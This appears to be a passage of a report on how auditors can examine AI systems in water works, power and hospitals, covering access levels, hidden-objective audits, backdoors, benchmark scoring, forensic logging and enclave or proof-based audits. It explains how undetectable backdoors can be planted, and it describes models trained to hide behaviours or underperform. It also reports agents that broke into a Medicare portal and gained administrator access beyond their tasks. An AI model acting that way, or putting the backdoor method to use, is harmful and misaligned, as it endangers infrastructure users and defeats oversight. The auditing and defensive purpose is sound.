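A researcher needs every level of access and the correct answers to draw the curves, and an auditor in a real dispute does not have these. The auditor has to use a rate from an earlier study, but rates vary even between similar systems. For example, more transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers on Mistral's model but not on the others. The curves also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and an auditor could not know in advance which run would be best. However, a better method than these probes might achieve more with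 the same resources.

Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with synthetic data, and the other used four language models on a benchmark. None used an infrastructure system. The experiment gives good reason to expect that the value of access depends on the auditor's question, but it does not show how much access to a hidden layer of a pump model would help an auditor.

### Searching for a hidden objective

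In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find this hidden objective in an auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

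The game supports the case for deeper access, but the teams that had the weights also had the training data, so the result does not show which mattered. Because only one team was limited to queries, skill or luck could also explain part of the difference. In a later game, auditors looked for models that deliberately performed badly on tests, and black-box access was again not enough to identify them.

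Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The behaviours included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent acted as the auditor and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the model's hidden behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another AI model to write many different passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. No white-box tool did as well overall. One, which altered the target's activations to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

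White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest group, no tool, white-box or black-box, added more than 2.1 percentage points. Sometimes the auditing agent had the right evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool for reading its activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions.

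These results weaken the assumption that an auditor with more access will find more. White-box access may still be useful, because the results depend on the tools and on the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence. The scoring was generous, since a utility would have to investigate the nine wrong guesses as well as the right one.

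An audit contract needs to define even black-box access carefully, because a vendor's ordinary chat window would not let an auditor use the plain-text method that worked best.

White-box methods are also still developing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way for auditors to bring out hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it, by fine-tuning a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. The method worked in controlled settings, but its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

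### Backdoors that survive full access

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect. For some models, this is true even if the auditor has the weights and the training data. An efficient method is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model. The proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

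One of their constructions defeats black-box audits of any model. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The developer adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a plant, the signature might be in the last decimal places of the sensor readings. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the model's answer with whatever the developer wants. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

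Valid signatures are so rare that an auditor who can only send queries has practically no chance of finding one. An auditor with the weights might notice the signature checker, but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

Another construction hides the backdoor from an auditor with the weights as well. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by whether this sum is positive or negative:

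Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest developer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ, whereas a dishonest one draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. The pattern ensures that adding a secret key to any input shifts the value in each inner bracket by about one half plus a whole number, and the whole number doesn't affect the cosine. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the sum. The model's output therefore changes from "contaminated" to "safe", although the readings have barely changed.

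Without the key, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to solve a type of lattice problem that much of quantum-resistant cryptography relies on. The developer otherwise follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, so checking them would not reveal the backdoor. Formal proof faces the same obstacle, because a verifier that could efficiently clear every network of this type that has no backdoor would also expose the networks that have one.

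Goldwasser and colleagues describe the full-access result as a proof of concept. Developers usually start a network from random numbers and train all its layers, and they leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. The attacker must also be able to alter the readings that reach the model. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can steal the key by subtracting one version from the other.

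Some more common backdoors are less secure against auditors. An attacker can poison a model's training data with examples that pair a trigger with the wrong answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers cases in which the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on such examples. An auditor with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can then reconstruct the rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure, since that procedure learns the rule from such examples.

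This does not contradict the 2022 proof, because Goldwasser and colleagues' full-access backdoor enters through the random numbers. It also does not help an auditor who has never seen the trigger. Examples usually come from red-teaming or incident investigations, by which time the backdoor may already have done harm.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. If the developer supplies only computing power, the customer could provide the random numbers for training and demand cryptographic evidence that the developer used them. This is much harder to arrange when the developer also designs the model. An operator could also run the model on several copies of each reading, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This cancels out triggers that are small compared with the noise. But too much noise would make the model useless, and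 an attacker who knew the noise level could use a larger trigger.

Further training is not a reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

The independent shut-off at the water works is probably also the most practical defence against a backdoor, as long as the attacker cannot alter its sensor.

### Matching access to the question

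The table lists the least access an auditor seems to need to answer some common audit questions at a water works. "Inference" marks answers based on reasoning rather than a direct test. The experiments and proofs in the last column concern other kinds of system, so applying them to a water works is also an inference.

| Audit question | Least access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model miss contamination in prepared tests? | Black-box | Inference from the statistics of repeated trials |
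| Does it give warnings more readily in one district than in another? | Black-box, with many queries | Goyal and colleagues, on small classifiers |
| Are the answers that the vendor reports the model's real ones? | Black-box, if the auditor can run a copy directly | Inference |
| The same question, if the vendor relays every answer | Grey-box, for a weak indication | Goyal and colleagues, on small classifiers |
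| Is the control-room assistant lying? | Grey-box with one hidden layer, but unreliable for unfamiliar lies | Goyal and colleagues, on four language models |
| Does the assistant have a hidden objective? | Black-box finds some; no level is dependable | Sheshadri and colleagues, on 56 language models |
| Could any readings in a stated range prevent a warning? | White-box | Proofs about small neural networks, including some for power grids |
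| Has the developer planted a backdoor? | No level of access is enough in every case | Goldwasser and colleagues, by proof for simple networks |
| Did the training data include floods? | Outside-the-box | Inference |
| Does the shut-off work if the model fails? | Access to the equipment, but none to the model | Inference |

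## What must an auditor see besides the model?

A model's weights determine how it responds to any set of readings, but an auditor also needs outside-the-box access to learn where the training data came from, who chose the alarm threshold and how often the night shift dismissed a warning. Brundage and colleagues recommend access that includes training processes, governance records and staff interviews. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole system from examining one component.

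### Training data and test data

An auditor who knows where the training data came from can tell which conditions the model had a chance to learn. At the water works, the auditor would ask which river, seasons and makes of sensor the recordings came from, and who marked the contamination events in them. If staff marked only the events that a laboratory confirmed, the model may have learned to treat the others as normal water. Unmarked faults also appear in the training data of two sets of NASA spacecraft recordings that researchers often use to test fault detectors, according to Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*. Detectors usually learn from normal operation alone, so they may learn to treat those faults as normal. Public datasets can contain other errors, and attackers can tamper with training data, as later sections explain.

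The auditor needs the test data mainly to look for leakage, which happens when information from the test reaches the model or its developers in advance. Leakage happens easily with sensor recordings because a developer who divides a year of readings at random will put nearly identical moments in both the training set and the test set. Testing on a later period than the training data avoids this.

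Leakage can also come from the alarm threshold. Most detectors give each moment a score and raise an alarm when the score passes the threshold. Kim and colleagues found that developers of existing methods chose the threshold after examining the test data, or reported whichever threshold gave the best result. A plant operator cannot do that, because the faults the detector must catch have not happened yet. An auditor should therefore ask for dated records showing when the developer fixed the threshold.

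### How a scoring rule can make guessing look good

Researchers usually score detectors for industrial sensors by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged readings that belong to a fault, and recall is the share of faulty readings that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For years, most researchers also applied a rule called point adjustment before calculating F1. If a detector flags a single reading during a fault, the rule counts every reading in that fault as detected.

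Suppose a test recording has 1,000 readings, of which 100 belong to one contamination event. Detector A flags ten readings at random, one of which falls within the event. Detector B flags 60 of the contaminated readings and ten clean ones.

| | Detector A (random) | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated readings flagged | 1 | 60 |
| Clean readings flagged | 9 | 10 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| F1 after point adjustment | 0.96 | 0.95 |

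Point adjustment gives A credit for all 100 contaminated readings. Its precision rises from 1/10 to 100/109 and its recall from 1/100 to 1, which ranks it above B. A could easily get this credit by luck, since ten random flags have about a 65% chance of hitting the event at least once.

The rule has a sensible motive, since one alert during a fault may be enough for staff to act. But a single hit on a long event earns a hundred credits, while a false alarm loses only one.

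Kim and colleagues tested the effect on recordings from two small-scale water systems built for research, a treatment plant with 51 sensors and a distribution network with 123 sensors and actuators. With point adjustment, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 on the treatment plant and 0.965 on the network, higher than all seven published methods in the comparison. Without it, F1 fell to 0.216 and 0.109. The effect was weaker on recordings from computer servers, where faults were shorter and random flags were less likely to hit them.

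Even without point adjustment, an untrained neural network scored 0.789 on the treatment plant, better than five of the seven published methods. Its output largely reflected how large the readings were, and many of the faults were sudden jumps. An auditor should therefore ask how a vendor's model compares with a trivial alternative, such as a fixed limit on each sensor.

### What evaluators use instead

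Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for the whole event only if the detector flags more than a set percentage of it. With the limit at 20%, detector B would still get the extra credit, but A would not. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a set of industrial tests, uses two other rules. One counts each event once, however long it lasts. Detector A would then have one success and nine false alarms, for an F1 of 0.18. B would do no better if its ten false flags came at separate times, since each could send a technician out for nothing. The other rule gives credit only if the detector flags the event soon enough after it begins. This suits a water works, where a warning after two hours may be useless.

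Researchers have also adopted several more elaborate measures. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could still do well under them. For each of 250 recordings, Lyu checked whether random scores reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. With one random attempt, they did so on at most 11% of recordings under any of the new measures.

The results changed when Lyu allowed several random attempts and kept only the best. Under a measure called affiliation F1, the best of three attempts succeeded on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 on 98%. Under measures based on AUROC, the best of 41 succeeded on at least 60%. Random scores average about 0.5 on AUROC but vary widely when a recording contains one short fault, so the best of many attempts can score well by chance. Random attempts succeeded much less often under most measures based on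 precision, because the precision of random flags rarely exceeds the share of readings that are faulty, typically about 0.3% in these recordings.

Evaluators can also subtract the score that guessing would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies this correction to one of the newer measures:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

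If random scores average 0.60 and a perfect detector scores 1, a reported 0.80 becomes 0.50.

A vendor's reported F1 of 0.96 means little unless the auditor knows the scoring rule, how the vendor chose the threshold and how many runs it tried before reporting one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of confirming the company's. For a fault detector, an auditor can calculate any of these measures without the model, using the detector's score for each moment and the true times of the faults.

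### Exam questions for control-room assistants

The format of a test matters for language models too. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, has tested them on power-sector questions. EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that 94 EPRI specialists wrote and reviewed questions in 35 fields. Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs* puts the set at more than 2,100 questions and answers. The scores in the table come from slides for EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) and cover four leading models of late 2025, all with web search. Hard questions count three times as much as easy ones.

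| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 52% |

A utility that saw only the multiple-choice scores would have no reason to prefer one of these models over another, even though their open-ended scores differ by up to 15 points. The top models scored between 46% and 71% on expert-level open-ended questions.

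Guessing probably explains only part of the gap. If every question had four options, a model that could answer 63% without them and guessed the rest would score about 72%, well short of 88%. The options may also help a model retrieve the right answer or rule out wrong ones. An engineer who asks an assistant why a transformer has tripped does not supply four possible answers, so the open-ended score is the better guide to that use.

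Open-ended answers are harder to mark. According to EPRI Journal, software marks them, and specialists can review difficult or high-stakes answers. An auditor would need the marking rules and a sample of marked answers to check whether the software had accepted dangerous answers because they resembled correct ones. EPRI ran each model three times and reported the median rather than only the best run.

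Developers have since released stronger models than these four, so the percentages are out of date. The difference between formats has persisted, according to EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, a website that adds results for new models.

### Outcome data and Epic's sepsis alert

To find out whether a clinical alert works, an auditor needs records of what happened to the patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

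In 2021, a University of Michigan team published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in JAMA Internal Medicine. The team compared the scores the model had produced during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with the patients' records. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays. The AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all stays.

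*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an average AUROC of 0.65, similar to the Michigan result.

One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by repeating their suspicion. An auditor could have seen from the model's formula that it included antibiotics, but would have needed the patients' records, with the time of each order, to find out how often the model warned anyone early enough to help.

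These results are out of date for hospitals that have updated. Epic released a second version in 2022 without the earlier design problems, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. This was an improvement on the first version, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. The second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team counted only warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

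The outcome data also showed problems that were not visible in the AUROC. To catch 60% of cases, one system would have needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another a threshold of 37, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's recommendation to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases if the excluded ones count as missed. An auditor should therefore ask which cases a developer left out and why.

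### Configuration

The same model can perform very differently depending on its settings and on how evaluators count its predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the second version of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently, so its scores did not influence treatment.

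The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 480 over five days, but evaluators often keep only one per stay. Tuttle and colleagues first used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score at any time for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked at each hour of every stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from about six to 24.

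Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to avoid overwhelming staff. When Tuttle and colleagues muted the model for eight hours after each alert, its AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert could silence the model just before the patient became ill. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts.

The two teams' results are not directly comparable. The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, and Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged each prediction over the next four hours. Still, a hospital should test its own muting rule before relying on it. Auditors need the settings in use at the site, including thresholds and muting periods, because the model's weights do not contain them.

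### Incident records, overrides and interviews

An auditor can find and count faults that the system missed by comparing its warnings with incident records. At the water works, these records would include laboratory results, customer complaints and repair tickets, all of which exist whether or not the model gave a warning.

Override records show where operators disagreed with the system. If staff reject most warnings in the week after each filter change, the model may be misclassifying the change as contamination. Without incident records, though, an auditor cannot tell whether the warnings were correct.

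Interviews can reveal habits that no system records, such as unplugging a troublesome sensor during cleaning, which leaves the model with the sensor's last reading. They can also explain gaps in the records, such as when staff never log overrides because the form takes ten minutes. The auditor should check what people say against the logs where possible.

### What logs must record

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after something has gone wrong, to a standard that can withstand challenge in court or before a regulator. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out what investigators can collect with different kinds of access. It uses "grey-box" for access to material from a system's deployment, such as logs, prompts, settings and records of the system's actions, without the model's weights or training data. This report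 counts access to most of that deployment material as "outside-the-box". An audit contract that promises only "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous, so it should list the items the auditor can see.

Evidence about an AI system disappears at different speeds. The model's intermediate calculations may vanish within a single request. The full text given to a language model, including any documents it retrieved, is usually lost unless the operator saves it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the organisation harmed first often cannot get the evidence that would best explain the cause. Operators therefore need to set up logging, and agree on access with the developer, before an incident.

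Applied to the water works, their approach suggests records like these:

| Record, with exact times | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Readings from the sensor and as the model received them | Did the sensor fail, or did software change the reading on the way? |
| Model version, threshold and muting settings | Which system made the decision? |
| The model's score and any warning or command | Did the model miss the event, or did something suppress its warning? |
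| State of the shut-off and standby pump | Did the safeguards work? |
| What staff saw and did | Did the warning reach someone in time? |
| For an AI agent, its full instructions, retrieved documents and actions | Did it follow a bad instruction, rely on a false document or exceed its permissions? |

The model version is especially easy to lose. A vendor may update a cloud service between the failure and the investigation, so the investigator tests a model that did not cause the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and retrieved data behind it. An operator that holds its own copy of the model could store a digital fingerprint of the model file with each log entry. With a cloud service, the operator would depend on the vendor to identify the version.

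In an invented case that illustrates the effect of access, an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour with high confidence to tampered training examples. The firm has only its logs, so it can establish how the failure unfolded with only medium confidence. An outside regulator sees the harmful answers but cannot establish their cause, partly because the developer has since updated the model. Nobody has yet tested the proposed investigation procedure across a range of real cases.

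The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to trace how they functioned. It does not specify how to prove which model version was running.

### What delayed review costs

Even a complete log is of little use until someone reads it. The June 2026 incident at OpenAI, mentioned earlier, is an example. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament, using Australian dates:

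| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the evidence existed before the review. OpenAI then took another four weeks to notify the agency, through an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

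The known harm was limited. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. However, the portal would run commands from the public internet without a password, which someone else could have exploited, and its owner received no warning from OpenAI for 83 days.

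Late review would do more harm in a plant. If an agent at the water works changed one pump setting a week without permission, an eight-week delay would allow about eight changes before anyone looked, and each could affect the supply. Old sensor logs might also have been overwritten by then. An auditor can measure the delay by arranging a harmless unauthorised action, such as an agent's attempt to open a dummy file, and timing how long the operator takes to notice it. If the vendor holds the logs, the auditor should run the same test on the vendor.

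## How can access be given without exposing trade secrets or the plant?

Owners have good reason to keep private much of what an auditor needs to see. A developer that hands over its model's weights gives away a working copy of its product. Its training methods and software may also be trade secrets, and McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, point out that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. The operator has to guard its network diagrams, control logic and lists of known weak points. Hospitals hold patients' records, and utilities hold meter readings that can show when a house is empty. Auditors also need to keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on them.

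The law protects some of this material. US federal law exempts sensitive information about the electric grid from public records requests, and health privacy rules limit who can see patients' records. The EU's AI Act requires authorities and notified bodies to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. An operator can usually show such material to an auditor under a contract that limits its use, but the auditor may not be able to publish the details behind a finding.

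### Five working arrangements

The simplest protection is to have the auditor work on the host's premises and computers, and to have the host check any notes before the notes leave the site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. This suits network diagrams, which an auditor may need to study only once. But time on site is short, and the host may not allow the auditor's own software on its machines. Team members who have seen a restricted document may also be unable to explain their conclusions to colleagues who haven't.

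A secured remote interface gives the auditor more time. The developer decides which operations the auditor can run and what data can leave. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an interface that allows some white-box work, such as recording activations and calculating gradients, while the weights stay with the developer. Even a basic interface can leak secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary queries to infer how a model works, extract its training data or train a copy. A developer may respond by limiting the number of queries, which makes it harder to measure a failure rate. The developer can also usually see the auditor's queries.

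Auditors who spend months or years inside a company can read records as they appear and learn which staff to ask. The company has to trust only a few people, but those people may lose some of their independence, as discussed later in this report. Goyal and colleagues describe a range from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. A small water company could hardly afford an embedded auditor, but a supplier whose model runs at fifty utilities could host one for all of them.

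A simulated copy of the plant removes the biggest danger for the operator, because nothing the auditor does there can stop a real pump. The operator can also disguise place names and network addresses. An accurate copy would still be useful to an attacker, so it needs the same protection as the diagrams, but a less accurate one gives weaker evidence. The auditor could check the copy's accuracy by replaying a few weeks of past pump commands and comparing the resulting pressures with those the plant recorded.

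Finally, the auditor can write two reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend a full version for the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summarised or redacted one for the public. The public report on a waterworks could describe a failure caused by a frozen sensor without naming the site. Outsiders would then have to take some of the auditor's reasoning on trust.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to see. *Auditor in a box* proposes repeating such checks regularly by running an open-weight language model on protected hardware. The two sides would still have to agree on what the model should check and what happens when it makes a mistake.

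### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face breach combined supervised work on site with a redacted public report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, after their first drafts raised questions about the data.

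The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded an event on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

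The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used a shared message board. The investigators tested how complete this set was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Auditors elsewhere could use the same check when a company chooses the evidence and there is a second record to compare it with.

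The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with records of what the model had done and no way to test what it would do in other conditions.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. METR reports that the model made errors the investigators missed for some time, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

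OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. It limited them to quoting 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. The investigators state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. One noted redaction covers how the company trained and used the main model.

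OpenAI calls the work an independent investigation. METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The evidence improved because the investigators could say what was missing and OpenAI chose to supply it. A water company and its vendor could give the auditor a right to say what is missing and receive it by agreeing on terms before anything goes wrong. Their contract could let the auditor set the dates, draw random samples from the logs and state publicly when a redaction affects a conclusion.

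### Running a hidden test on a hidden model

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, explains that programs work on unencrypted data inside this area and that the hardware encrypts the data again on the way out. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for an audit in which neither side has to show its secrets to the other:

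1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and test data.
2. The enclave starts and creates a new encryption key. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody can extract. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and make sure that the measurement matches the software they expected.
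4. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, each encrypted so that only the enclave can open it.
5. The enclave calculates a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It then runs the test and produces a single overall score.
6. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

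At the water works, the utility could supply its sensor recordings in the same way, so that the vendor would not see them either.

Limiting the output to one score makes it harder for malicious test code to leak the weights, but it also hides useful detail. The auditor might learn that the contamination model missed four of 300 events but not which four, so the parties should agree beforehand to release the failed cases as well. ANSSI warns that an enclave does not hide the program it starts with, so a vendor would have to load any secret code afterwards from encrypted storage.

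Google piloted this kind of evaluation in 2026 on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used unreleased questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, in 2024, used only public material. The enclaves in the Google pilot ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep Google from seeing their questions.

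*Double Blind Evals* (2026), which describes the procedure with OpenMined's software, notes that the enclave's host has one special power, the ability to switch it off. An audit contract should require the auditor to report any interrupted run, because a developer hosting the enclave could otherwise stop a test it expected to fail.

The cost depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version answered 51% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A signed score for a compressed model may therefore mislead customers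 who use the full one.

GPUs with built-in protection have greatly reduced the overhead of using enclaves. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight such GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, report that the protection added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4% when the auditor's software recorded activations. That software makes the main processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time, and each must cross an encrypted link. In timings on another model, the software slowed runs more than the enclave did. A run took 0.45 seconds with neither, 1.57 seconds with the software alone, and 2.17 seconds with both.

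Few plants would need such powerful hardware for a monitoring model. The power-flow networks in the 2026 verification competition were less than one ten-thousandth the size of the model that Schnabl and colleagues ran on ordinary processors.

Both sides still have to trust the hardware's maker, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks that have broken enclaves' protection. Running the audit on two manufacturers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce, but breaking either enclave would be enough to leak the weights. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers it unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable for governing AI. These assumptions are probably easier to accept for a pump model, whose theft might cost a vendor some sales, than for a model that could help attackers around the world.

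### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the hardware with mathematics. It lets a developer prove that its model earned a certain score without revealing the model:

1. The developer publishes a commitment C, a code calculated from the weights w and a random number r. Nobody can work out the weights from C, and the developer cannot later find different weights that match it.
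2. The auditor sends the test data D.
3. The developer runs the model and reports the score S.
4. The developer's software converts the whole calculation into equations and uses them to prove that it knows values of w and r for which

   C = commit(w, r) and S = score(w, D)

5. The auditor checks the proof with a separate program. The chance that it accepts a false proof is negligible.

The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the test, or it could train a new model on the questions. It sees the questions in step 2, so the auditor cannot safely use them again. An enclave avoids this problem because it hides the test as well as the model.

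For large models, the main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token on one processor core for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, without describing how the measurement was set up. At that speed, proving a 100-token answer would take more than four hours, and proving 500 such answers would take about 87 days. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced that it had made these proofs practical, and it published early results from a single GPU. Its system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time and rounds the numbers in the model's main calculations to integers. The company says both limits are temporary. An auditor would need to check that the rounded model behaves like the one in use.

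Proofs about a plant's own model could be much quicker. If proof time were proportional to the number of parameters, the largest of the competition's power-flow networks, with 680,000 parameters, would need about a hundredth of a second per set of readings, and 3,000 tests would take less than a minute. Fixed overhead would add to that, but the estimate suggests that proofs would be practical for a vendor's pump model long before they were practical for a control-room assistant.

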